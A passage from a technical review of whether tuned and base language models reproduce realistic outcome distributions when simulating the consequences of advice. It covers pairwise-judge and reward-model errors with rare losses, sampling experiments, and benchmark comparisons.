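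### Why one outcome per label is not enough

Now suppose the simulator is fully repaired and writes the unpaid invoice in exactly 10% of accounts. The judge sees one simulated outcome of A and one of B, and picks the advice with the better result. A still wins 90% of comparisons, because its outcome in those is +1, which beats B's 0.2.

A comparison records which outcome was better, but not that A's losses are a hundred times the size of B's gain. Against an alternative with a certain outcome, A wins most comparisons whenever its median outcome is better, and the median ignores the size of rare losses. Liang and colleagues define hindsight value as an average, but their labels are pairwise choices, and choices between single sampled outcomes don't always rank advice by its average.

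A reward model is trained on the advice and the judge's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the worse advice wins 90% of comparisons, its reward is higher by log 9, or about 2.2 points. Training the policy on this reward can then amplify the mistake. With β = 0.1, a 2.2-point lead multiplies the odds of recommending A over B by about 3.5 billion at the optimum.

A less decisive judge doesn't solve the problem. If the judge chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the outcomes' values as scores, A wins 69% of the comparisons in which it pays off and almost none of the others, which comes to 62% overall. If the same judge compared the two averages instead, A would win only 21% of the time.

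Skobelev and colleagues mention a similar result about raters who disagree. When developers pool choices from people with different criteria, the learned reward follows a Borda count, which ranks an option by how often it beats the alternatives, instead of any shared utility. For a reward model that isn't given the simulated outcome, variation between outcomes has much the same effect as variation between raters.

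One solution is to show the judge k independent outcomes of A and have it compare their average with B. For k up to 26, a single loss pulls A's average below 0.2, so A wins only if none of the k outcomes is a loss. The probability of that is 0.9^k, which is 53% at k = 6 and 48% at k = 7, so B wins most comparisons from k = 7 on.

| Outcomes averaged (k) | A wins, realistic simulator | A wins, simulator sharpened with γ = 2 |
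|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 96% |
| 7 | 48% | 92% |
| 20 | 12% | 78% |
| 100 | 1% | 97% |

Averaging more accounts from the sharpened simulator helps a little at first, because each extra account is another chance for the loss to appear. With many accounts, however, the average settles at 0.74 and A wins nearly every time. The judge needs both a realistic spread and enough outcomes to represent it. Even with a realistic spread, the labels only just favor B at k = 7, so a developer would want considerably more than seven outcomes.

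Numerical ratings are another option. A reward model trained with squared error to predict each outcome's value will learn the average, even from single draws, and will value A at −1.1. But this only works if the rating scale reflects the size of the loss. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge might give the paid job a 5, the safe job a 4 and the unpaid job a 1. A then averages 4.6 and again ranks above the safe job, because a loss of 20 lowers the rating by only a few points. A judge could also weigh several outcomes directly if one reply lists them with their probabilities, as in verbalized sampling, and those probabilities are right.

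### When lost spread does little harm

If the judge is risk-neutral, meaning it scores outcomes by their average value, lost spread matters only when it changes the average. When outcomes are symmetric, the average stays the same. Suppose a piece of advice gives −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives about 17%, 67% and 17%, and the average is still 0. Most single-draw comparisons with a certain alternative also favor the right option, because the median and average of a symmetric distribution are equal.

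A risk-averse judge, however, gives more weight to a loss of 1 than to a gain of 1. If a simulator narrows the symmetric distribution of outcomes, this judge rates the advice too highly, even though the simulated average is correct.

Lost spread also can't change a ranking when the alternatives are far enough apart. Sharpening can't raise A's average above its best outcome, so A can't overtake a guaranteed alternative worth more than 1. If the alternative is worth less than −1.1, A is the better choice anyway. The ranking can go wrong between those values, when a gamble with a common small gain and a rare large loss is compared with a modest, safe option. A good deal of the advice where caution matters involves this kind of comparison, including advice about contracts, insurance and medicines.

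Measures of spread may not show how far off the average score is. The total variation distance between the true and sharpened outcomes of A is only 0.09. Skobelev and colleagues use another measure, the collision ratio, which is the probability that two of the model's responses coincide divided by the same probability for the target population. A value above 1 means the model is too repetitive. For A at γ = 2 the ratio is about 1.19, which is low compared with the median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 that they found on survey questions for three of four tuned models before further training. Yet A's average score is off by 1.84. The error in an average can be as large as the total variation distance times the gap between the best and worst scores, which is 21 here.

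### What too much spread costs

Simulated outcomes can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues found that, before further training, the same four models had collision ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 on a set of programming problems, so at least one model was more varied than the human programmers. A consequence simulator could also produce too much spread if its base model wanders off topic or its prompt asks for unusual outcomes.

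One risk is that the simulator produces disasters too often. Suppose that only 2% of clients fail to pay. A's true average is then 0.58, and A is the better advice. If the simulator includes an unpaid invoice in 5% of accounts, the average falls to −0.05 and the judge ranks B higher. Flattening the distribution with an exponent of 0.83 would be enough to reverse the ranking. If the simulator exaggerates rare losses across many topics, the policy will learn to steer people away from reasonable risks, and averaging more accounts will only make the judge more confident in the error.

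The other problem is noise, which arises even if the extra variation has no tilt. If two safe pieces of advice are worth 0.2 and 0.1, the better one wins every comparison when the simulations are accurate. If the simulator adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1 to each outcome, the better one wins only about 53% of single-draw comparisons. It would take roughly 1,250 comparisons to distinguish that from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. Averaging does reduce this noise, but halving it takes four times as many simulator calls. Real risks add noise too. A's true outcomes have a standard deviation of 6.3, nearly five times the 1.3 difference between its average and B's. A developer who discards implausible accounts to reduce the noise therefore needs to keep the unpaid invoice, which is a real risk.

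## Tests against known distributions

Measuring how much spread a tuned model loses requires a known correct distribution, and the simplest way to get one is to state it in the prompt. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a tuned model from OpenAI, to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, giving one answer per call. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, GPT-4o answered A every time, whereas a perfect sampler would have answered A about 140 times.

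### One answer per call

Of the seven targets in this test, GPT-4o reproduced only the trivial one, which was to output 5 every time. Its answers to the others hardly varied:

| Target | Share of calls with the most frequent answer | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Two options at 70% and 30% (two versions) | 100% | 0.30 |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 or 5 at 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% | 0.50 |
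| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Five options at 20% each | 94% | 0.74 |

The total variation (TV) figures aren't comparable between rows. A model that always gives the most likely answer gets a TV of 1 minus that answer's probability, so 0.30 in the first row and 0.60 in the fourth both represent complete collapse. Jang and colleagues count anything above 0.20 as a failure. A simulator that never included the freelancer's invoice going unpaid would still pass, because leaving out a 10% outcome gives a TV of only 0.10.

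GPT-4o followed the instructions in part. It never gave the forbidden answers 2, 3 and 4, and when the researchers swapped the percentages for A and B, it switched from always answering A to always answering B. The stated proportions determined which answer it chose, but it then gave that answer every time instead of at the stated rate. So telling a tuned simulator that three laptops in ten have a dead battery by the afternoon probably won't make it write about a dead battery three times in ten.

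Raising the temperature can't correct this imbalance. In the 70/30 test, GPT-4o was about 2.5 million times as likely to answer A as B. Producing a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Even at 2, B would appear only about once in 1,600 calls. Without any instruction about proportions, A was about 665 times as likely as B, so asking for a mixture made the imbalance worse.

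GPT-4o is also bad at picking random numbers. Asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%. Because of this bias, having the model pick a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the matching outcome doesn't produce the target distribution. For the 70/30 target, a number below 0.70 means A. GPT-4o's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time even though it followed the procedure correctly. On a target with five options of unequal probability, it often didn't follow the procedure, and its answer matched its number in only 20% of calls.

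### What tuning changes

GPT-4o has no public base model, so Jang and colleagues used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for a matched comparison. They tested five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, five equal options, and two uneven five-way splits (40/10/0/10/40 and 50/20/10/10/10).

| | Base, mean TV | Tuned, mean TV | Base, 40/10/0/10/40 | Base, 50/20/10/10/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
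| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The tuned model was worse on average than its base model in every family, including Mistral. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised only, so preference training can't be the whole cause. The one clear exception among the individual targets was the 70/30 split for Llama, which the tuned model missed by 0.02 and the base model by 0.15.

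But the base models weren't good samplers either, and all three failed both uneven five-way targets. Their averages look weaker still against three calculated baselines that Jang and colleagues don't report. A model that always gave the same most likely answer would average 0.54 on these five targets, which is what the tuned Qwen scored. A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 because of random variation in 200 draws. A program that ignored the stated proportions and picked evenly among the options would average about 0.20, the same as the base models.

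The base models did better than such a program on the 70/30 target, so the proportions had some effect on their answers, but they did no better on the 50/20/10/10/10 target. These results are good evidence that base models keep producing varied answers, but much weaker evidence that they produce them in the right proportions.

The comparison is also flawed because the base and tuned models got different prompts. The base models' prompts included three worked examples, since base models don't reliably follow bare instructions, while the tuned models got only the request in their usual chat format. To remove this difference, Jang and colleagues used the same prompt throughout and changed only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted a base model's weights from its tuned version's, multiplied the difference by a factor α, and added the result to the base model's weights.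 This gives the base model at α = 0, the tuned model at α = 1, and a model pushed further in the same direction at α = 1.25.

| Mean TV at α = | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, supervised tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full tuning | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The error grows with the size of the update even though the prompt stays the same, so most of the gap comes from tuning. The prompt format also matters somewhat, since the tuned Qwen scored 0.540 in its chat format and 0.459 here. In the table, the first quarter of the update reduces accuracy only slightly, so a partly tuned model might make a reasonable simulator. However, the experiment measured only sampling, and a model with a quarter of its tuning may not follow instructions well enough to be useful.

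OLMo-2 is an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Its mean TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage after the base model made sampling worse, but the later stages started from an already narrowed model, so the increases don't show what each method would do alone. Further training doesn't always make sampling worse. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen base model trained on trillions more tokens with ordinary prediction, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

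### Describing a distribution instead of sampling from it

Jang and colleagues then returned to GPT-4o and tried ten prompts on the same five targets. They used eight to request one draw per call and two to request the whole distribution.

| Prompt | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| Adds a report of the model's past answers and how far off they were | 0.47 |
| User apologizes for unclear instructions and restates the target | 0.48 |
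| Gives the same report in the third person, about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Names mode collapse and tells the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Shows 20 example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Tells the model to imagine the draw step by step, silently | 0.43 |
| Random number and lookup | 0.48 |
| Request for a list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| Request for the probability of each option | 0.03 |

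All eight requests for single draws failed. The third-person version still instructed a chat assistant to give one answer, so its failure is weak evidence about simulator framing, which it may resemble.

Both requests for a description succeeded. For the last one, an ordinary program drew 200 answers from the probabilities GPT-4o had written. The average error was 0.03, no more than such a program would produce by chance when sampling from the exact target. Jang and colleagues call this gap between describing and sampling the KNOWS/DOES split, and they also found it in five other tuned models. Averaged over the same five targets, single draws gave a TV of 0.29 for GPT-5.4, 0.35 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.39 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 0.47 for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. When they wrote lists, all five models described every target to within 0.05. GPT-5.4 was clearly less collapsed than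 GPT-4o but still missed the five-way targets by 0.30 or more.

The lists aren't really samples, because GPT-4o wrote almost the same sequence each time, alternating heads and tails for the coin and grouping equal values together for an uneven target. A program has to choose the item at random, since always taking the first would bring back a single repeated answer. Length also matters, as a list of one failed as badly as a plain request. A list of five has to either leave out an outcome with a probability of 10% or double its share to 20%, a limit that written probabilities don't have.

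A more serious doubt about the result is that the prompt contained the target, so GPT-4o could describe it by repeating the numbers. In *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), the prompts usually gave a standard distribution's name and parameters, and often its formula, but the model had to calculate the probability of each outcome. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small tuned model, identified the distribution and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time for five of six families. Yet when it wrote out outcomes with probabilities, the median TV from the target was 0.71, about as high as for its draws. The model is far smaller than GPT-4o, so either its size or the need to calculate could explain the failure. Still, the result shows that a model can identify the right distribution and get the probabilities wrong. This matters for a consequence simulator, which has to work out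 the probabilities itself because nobody can give it the correct ones to copy.

### Survey answers without a stated target

Opinion surveys avoid the copying problem, because real answers provide a target that the prompt doesn't contain. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from surveys by the Pew Research Center. They compared two ways of getting GPT-4o to predict the spread of American opinion:

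- **Sampling by persona:** 100 calls per question, each with a one-sentence description of a different person's race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had a mean TV of 0.46 from the real ones.
- **Describing:** one call per question, asking for the percentage of people who would choose each answer. The mean TV was 0.22.

Sampling failed largely because GPT-4o treated each description as if it determined the person's opinion. In a test of 100 combinations of persona and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls for 57 of them. Real people who share those six attributes disagree. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question didn't help (0.48). A consequence simulator that reads a description of the user could fail in the same way, giving different outcomes to different users but the same outcome to similar users who took the same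 advice.

Describing the distribution was more accurate than sampling even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, where it seemed to have little relevant knowledge. The error on those questions was 0.34 for descriptions and 0.49 for sampling. But an average error of 0.22 still puts more than a fifth of the probability on the wrong answers. Pew publishes its results, so GPT-4o's training data may include some of them. For a new kind of advice, the training data might contain no such figures, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a description cannot be checked in advance without ground truth.

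Some applications need a separate answer from each simulated person. For these, the researchers varied the prompt between calls, using four orders for the answer options, three phrasings of the question and three positions for the persona. This works because a collapsed model often gives a different fixed answer to each version of the prompt. The mean TV fell from 0.46 to 0.36 without additional calls. In a test on 13 of the questions, reordering the options alone gave 60% of the improvement, and rephrasing alone gave 56%. Together they gave almost all of it. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words gave 13%, and raising the temperature to 1.5 gave about 15%.

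Almost any added variation will bring a single repeated answer closer to a spread-out target, so a lower TV doesn't prove that the new answers are realistic. Better evidence comes from the differences between Democratic and Republican personas, which followed the real differences more closely when the prompts were varied (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68). Pure noise would have blurred those differences. But in a smaller test with eight two-option questions, varying the prompt raised the error of the tuned Qwen2.5 7B from 0.15 to 0.22. Nobody knows why reordering the options changes the answer, so a given set of prompts isn't guaranteed to produce outcomes in the right proportions.

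An account of what happened after a purchase has no options to reorder, so only rephrasing the prompt is left. Jang and colleagues rephrased five open questions, on topics such as a person's occupation or main news source, for four small tuned models. This increased the variety of answers by about as much as going from one possible answer to 2.7 equally likely ones. They didn't compare the answers with those of real people, so it's unclear whether rephrasing also made them more accurate.

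### Training a model to sample

A more direct remedy is to train the model to produce outcomes in the right proportions. No single answer to a request for a 70/30 split is wrong, so the reward has to depend on a group of answers. But giving the whole group one score doesn't work with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that rewards each answer relative to its group's average. If every answer gets the same score, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing.

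Arabi and colleagues therefore give each answer a reward of

2 × (target probability of this outcome − its share among the other answers in the group).

Suppose the target is 70% lasting batteries and 30% dead ones, and a group of 11 answers contains 9 lasting and 2 dead. For each lasting battery, 8 of the other 10 answers match, so the reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.2. For each dead battery, only 1 of the other 10 matches, so the reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = +0.4. Training makes dead batteries more probable until the shares match the target. The researchers prove that, on average, these rewards reduce the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target. GRPO subtracts the group average, which adds a slight pull toward repetition of at most 0.016 in TV at their group size of 64.

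The size of the reward matters most for rare outcomes. A simpler version gives an answer +1 if its outcome is too rare in the group and −1 if it is too common. In a group of 64, an outcome's share among the other 63 answers is either zero or at least 1.6%. An outcome with a target of 0.1% therefore counts as too common whenever another answer shares it and too rare whenever none does, so training raises its probability to about 1.1%. On targets with many rare outcomes, training with the simpler reward ended at a median total variation distance of 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward.

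With the full reward, the small Qwen model improved greatly on the distributions used in training and less on new ones. The table shows the results for five families it had never seen. "Excess TV" is the measured TV minus what a perfect sampler would get by chance. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| | Excess TV | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
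| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Reinforcement learning with the new reward | 0.376 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

The new reward did better than supervised training without damaging the model's other abilities. But 0.376 is still a large error, and much of the remaining error on the training distributions came from draws that were far too spread out. The trained model also overestimated the chance of a very rare outcome. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, training reduced the probability the model gave heads from 68% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times too high.

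A second experiment came closer to what a simulator has to do. Arabi and colleagues trained the same model on drawing colored balls from an urn and on opinion questions from various countries, with the proportions stated in the prompt. They then removed the stated proportions, so the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. Training still eliminated 56% to 69% of the excess error, though each question in the experiment had at most six possible answers. It also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points out of 100.

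Skobelev and colleagues used records of real answers rather than a stated distribution. They trained four tuned models on individual people's answers to three large surveys, with the question and the person's demographic group in the prompt. Before this training, the median total variation distance (TV) from the real answers was between 0.32 and 0.76, depending on the model and survey. Training on all the training data reduced it to between 0.06 and 0.11. For people whose answers were not used in training, the final median was between 0.19 and 0.28, although some of those comparisons had as few as five people per group.

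Training on small datasets sometimes moved a model further from the correct collision ratio. Qwen3.5-2B began with almost exactly the right amount of repetition on the General Social Survey, an American survey, with a ratio of 0.99. Early training raised the ratio to 2.22. From about 3,000 examples on, all four models were within 10% of the correct ratio on all three surveys.

Fitting small samples can cause repetition. Suppose models are trained to simulate a fair coin, and half of the training runs produce a model that always answers heads while the other half produce one that always answers tails. The average over runs is 50/50, but each model only repeats itself. Skobelev and colleagues prove that such variation between runs always adds to repetition, as does the squared error of the average model. A third term, which depends on whether the errors fall on outcomes that are common in the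 target distribution, can offset both and leave a model too diverse.

Qwen3.5-4B was too repetitive on all three surveys but too varied on the programming problems. Training on survey answers made it more varied and training on human programs made it less so, in each case bringing it closer to the right level. A developer who measures lost spread on one task and corrects for it on another could therefore make the simulator's spread on the second task less realistic.

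A model can also repeat answers at the right rate but give them in the wrong proportions, since a 30/70 split produces repeats exactly as often as a 70/30 one. Before training, Qwen3.5-2B had collision ratios close to 1 on every survey, yet its median TV was at least 0.32.

### From short answers to accounts of consequences

Most of these tests use a letter, a number or a point on a scale as the answer. The model chooses it in one or two tokens, and the researcher only has to count the answers. In an account of the freelancer's job, the outcome can emerge gradually. If the client replies promptly in the second sentence, payment in the tenth becomes more likely. Small biases along the way could add up to the same ending every time, and a test with such short answers wouldn't detect them.

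The theory is of little use for longer texts. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between a model's repetition and the target's can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. Because that divergence adds up over the tokens of a text, the limit grows with the square root of the length for the same average error per token. Once the total divergence reaches 1, the limit no longer rules out any gap. Arabi and colleagues leave free-form text to future work and suggest replacing the stated distribution with example responses and a measure of how similar two responses are.

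Longer texts also usually lack a correct distribution. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* measured the variety of stories that began "Once upon a time", using a language model to label each story's genre, location and other features. Tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base models, and the gap widened with model size. But there is no correct share of stories set in a forest, so the study could compare the models' variety but not their accuracy. Consequences do have a correct distribution, though measuring it would require following people who took the advice.

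The stated-target tests also do not measure tilt toward good or bad outcomes, because nothing good or bad follows from A, B or 42. A tuned model that always gives the more likely of two neutral letters might behave differently if A meant that the client paid and B meant that the client disappeared.

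## Comparisons of matched base and tuned models

Other studies compare base and tuned models on questions about real life, where records of human behavior often provide the correct distribution of answers. The most informative studies compare a base model with a version tuned by the same developer. Both have the same architecture and pretraining text, so any difference in their answers most likely comes from the later training.

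Developers usually combine supervised tuning, preference training and other methods, so comparing a matched pair shows only their combined effect. Differences in prompting also complicate the comparison, because the two models tend to need different prompts. Some researchers give both the same prompt anyway, while others let each model answer in the way that suits it best.

### Questions on which people agree or disagree

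Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions that many people had answered, on subjects such as political opinions, moral dilemmas and risky bets. A model has to predict the percentage of people who chose each answer. There are 7,167 test cases about everyone in a dataset and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. The score compares the model's prediction with a guess that gives every answer an equal share:

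score = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, equal shares))

A perfect prediction scores 100, equal shares score 0 on average, and anything worse is negative. (The denominator is an average over the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly.)

Hu and colleagues used 13 matched pairs to find out when tuning helps. They sorted the questions by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally popular. On the questions with the most agreement, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (correlation −0.94), and above an entropy of about 0.8, tuning lowered the score. For a question with two answers, an entropy of 0.8 is roughly a 76/24 split.

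The base model would therefore be the better choice for the laptop battery, at 70/30, and the tuned model for the freelancer's invoice, at 90/10. This result counts against using base models to supply rare losses, but TV is a poor guide to rare losses. A simulator that never writes the unpaid invoice has a TV of 0.10 from the truth, and one that writes it in 30% of accounts has a TV of 0.20, so the benchmark would rank the first above the second. Yet with the first simulator, the risky job is valued at +1 and the judge wrongly recommends it. With the second, the job is valued at −5.3 and the judge makes the right choice, although the expected loss is exaggerated.

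The base models may also do better on divisive questions because they spread probability widely when they can't predict the answers. This scores well when people split almost evenly, since equal shares are then nearly correct. The base models' overall scores were low enough to make this explanation plausible. The best, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, only modestly better than equal shares.

Across all questions, large tuned models scored higher. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 13.3 to 27.6 with tuning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a tuned model from early 2025, had the highest score, 40.8. Small models often got worse with tuning, and the tuned OLMo-2-7B scored −21.4. Hu and colleagues also estimated how much of tuning's effect comes from narrower predictions. Narrowing lowered scores by 1.74 points on average, while tuning's other effects raised them by 6.46, probably because tuned models follow the instructions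 better.

These results depend on how the researchers obtained the predictions. For base models, they used the probability of each answer letter. They asked tuned models to state percentages, which they had found worked better than using letter probabilities. The comparison is fair, but it shows tuned models at their best. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o describes distributions far better than it samples from them, so a tuned simulator that writes one account per call would probably do worse than these scores suggest.

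### Games with and without a history

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) gave both models in each of 120 matched pairs the record of a game up to a human player's decision, then read off each model's probabilities for the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". The data contain 10,050 decisions from games in which players bargained over a sum that lost value each round, decided up to 20 times whether to believe a seller, negotiated a price, or played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a similar game.

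For each pair and type of game, the winner was the model whose probabilities correlated better with the players' choices. Shapira and colleagues left out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, and pairs in which neither reached a correlation of 0.3.

| Setting | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
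| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| **All multi-round games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The prompt format doesn't explain the base models' lead. They won about five times as often as the tuned models whether both were prompted in plain text or in the tuned model's chat format, which no base model had been trained on.

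The tuned models' wins are just as consistent. They did better on all 12 types of one-shot game and in the first round of bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23). From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same three games. The advantage seems to shift to base models once players have something to react to.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning makes a model predict what people *should* do. This works fairly well in one-shot games, because people's choices there correlate at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The tuned models' predictions correlated more strongly with that equilibrium than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28 on average). After a few rounds of a repeated game, people retaliate and reward loyalty, so the equilibrium predicts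 their choices less well.

Many consequences of advice have this kind of history. Suppose the freelancer's client has already paid late twice and ignored a reminder. A tuned simulator may lean toward the sensible next step, a polite exchange and a bank transfer, whereas real clients and freelancers at that stage act in many different ways. The game results favor a base model for the later parts of such a story and a tuned model for the opening.

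But correlation doesn't measure spread. A model that gives acceptance a probability of 51% whenever players accept and 49% whenever they refuse has a perfect correlation, and so does one that gives 99% and 1%. Base models could therefore correlate better in every comparison and still produce rare decisions at the wrong rate. The pairs also aren't independent, because all 120 come from only 23 model families, and Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons in multi-round games. Shapira and colleagues treat the pairs as independent when they calculate their very small p-values, so the agreement between families is better evidence.

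### Psychology experiments and newer models

A stricter measure is the probability that a model assigned to what each person did. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) applied it to Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. The model reads a transcript up to a response, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that response. A model that leaves out rare outcomes therefore receives a large penalty when they occur. On the freelancer's question, a model with the true 90/10 split would have an average penalty of 0.33. If it gave the unpaid invoice 1.2%, the result of sharpening with γ = 2, the average penalty would be 0.45, and if it gave 0%, the average penalty would be infinite.

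Binz and colleagues found that base models did better in almost every direct comparison, across Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. The average gap in Cohen's d, which measures differences in standard deviations, was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for adding vision. These differences are consistent but small, since even 0.2 is usually considered a small effect.

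The gap has grown over time. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so a newer tuned model may still predict people better than an older tuned one. But a developer who uses a tuned model as a simulator instead of its base model now gives up more than in earlier generations.

Narrower predictions can't be the whole reason, because tuning also changes which response the model ranks first. Binz and colleagues found that the accuracy of the model's top guess changed after tuning, which would not happen if tuning only concentrated probability on the base model's top guess. No temperature setting can restore the original ranking, since temperature never changes the order of the options.

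Telling the model about the participant's age, nationality, education and so on hardly helped, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, but training on human behavior did help. Centaur, a Llama model tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, improved by 0.28 on tasks that were new to it. In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, Centaur also beat its base model and, unlike the instruction-tuned version, kept the base model's strength on divisive questions. However, its overall score of 8.5 was lower than the instruction-tuned model's 16.6.

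### Isolating the effect of preferences

A matched pair can't show which part of tuning caused the differences between the models. Tuned models often learn from text that other models wrote, and that alone could make them less like people. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, removed this possibility by using only Reddit and StackExchange answers that people had written and other people had voted on.

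They trained two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on these answers and varied only the weight given to each answer. Equal weights teach a model to imitate everyone who answered, while preference weights favor the answers with more votes. For a question with one popular and one unpopular answer, the strongest setting weights them 88% and 12% instead of 50% each.

The stronger the weighting, the less probability the model gave to human answers it hadn't seen. The same thing happened when Yuan and colleagues reversed the weights to favor unpopular answers, and shuffling the weights at random lowered that probability at least as much. Only the models' agreement with human votes depended on the direction of the weighting. So the loss comes from concentrating on some answers at the expense of others, whatever the reason for choosing them.

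Standard DPO had a similar effect. Starting from a model already fitted to the human answers, it moved the model closer to people's preferences but further from their answers. Yuan and colleagues also derive the only kind of reward that would avoid this, one that corrects exactly the starting model's errors. They looked for such a signal in three preference datasets, but any agreement between raters' choices and the required correction disappeared or reversed when they compared answers of similar length.

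This experiment supports the formal argument that a reward can narrow a model even if raters don't prefer typical text. However, it covers how people answer questions online, and its starting models had already been instruction-tuned. It shows that preference training can cause a loss of human variety, but it doesn't measure how much of the loss in a commercial chat model comes from that training.

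### Ten answers to the same factual question

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, compared the variety of answers from the tuned model Qwen3-14B and its base model. Each model answered 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times at temperature 1, and a program grouped answers that shared enough pairs of characters. The ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the tuned model. All ten answers fell into one group on 28.5% of the questions for the tuned model and 1% for the base model.

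The base model's score of 9.26 out of a possible 10 for variety is less impressive given the questions. One of them asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. They pass through the body harmlessly, and the tuned model gave that answer every time. If a consequence simulator described someone eating the seeds ten times, ten harmless endings would be right, and nine different endings would include several false ones. Variety would be realistic only if the task were to imitate what people *believe* about watermelon seeds.

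It is also possible that the base model gave far fewer than nine different answers and simply worded them differently. The grouping can't separate these cases, because it compares characters and not meanings. Two of Liu's own checks suggest that wording matters a great deal:

- **Length.** On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 tokens to 200 increased the tuned model's groups from 3.02 to 8.30. More room to write produced almost as many groups as switching to the base model had.
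- **Meaning.** On the full set of 790 questions, the tuned model's answers formed a single group 40% of the time when the program compared characters, and 79% of the time when it compared numerical representations of meaning.

Liu reports that the base model's answers were meaningful rather than random text, but bases this on reading some of them. The comparison therefore shows that the base model seldom repeats its wording, but not how much of that variety reflects knowledge and how much is noise. In the benchmark of Hu and colleagues, tuned models did better than base models where people agree, which is a reason to suspect that some of the variety is noise.

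The size of the loss also varied greatly with the tuning recipe. Mistral 7B went from 9.28 groups to 8.63 after supervised tuning and 8.01 after DPO. Llama 3.1 8B, which another team tuned into Tülu 3, went from 9.46 to 9.02, then back up to 9.31. A tuned model can evidently keep most of its base model's variety, at least by this measure.

### A score for optimism

A simulator can have the right amount of variety and still lean toward good news. To look for this tilt, Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, online shops and exercise habits. They asked each model for the probability that things go well and, in a separate call, the probability that they don't. The two answers should add up to 100. The score for a scenario is

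P(good) − (100 − P(bad)),

and Cho and Koshiyama call a positive average optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

One scenario describes a student who has attended most classes and reviewed the material but finds some topics unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 estimated a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. A 20% chance of failing implies an 80% chance of passing, so the score is 72 − 80 = −8, which is mildly pessimistic. But its average score over all 60 scenarios was +10.0.

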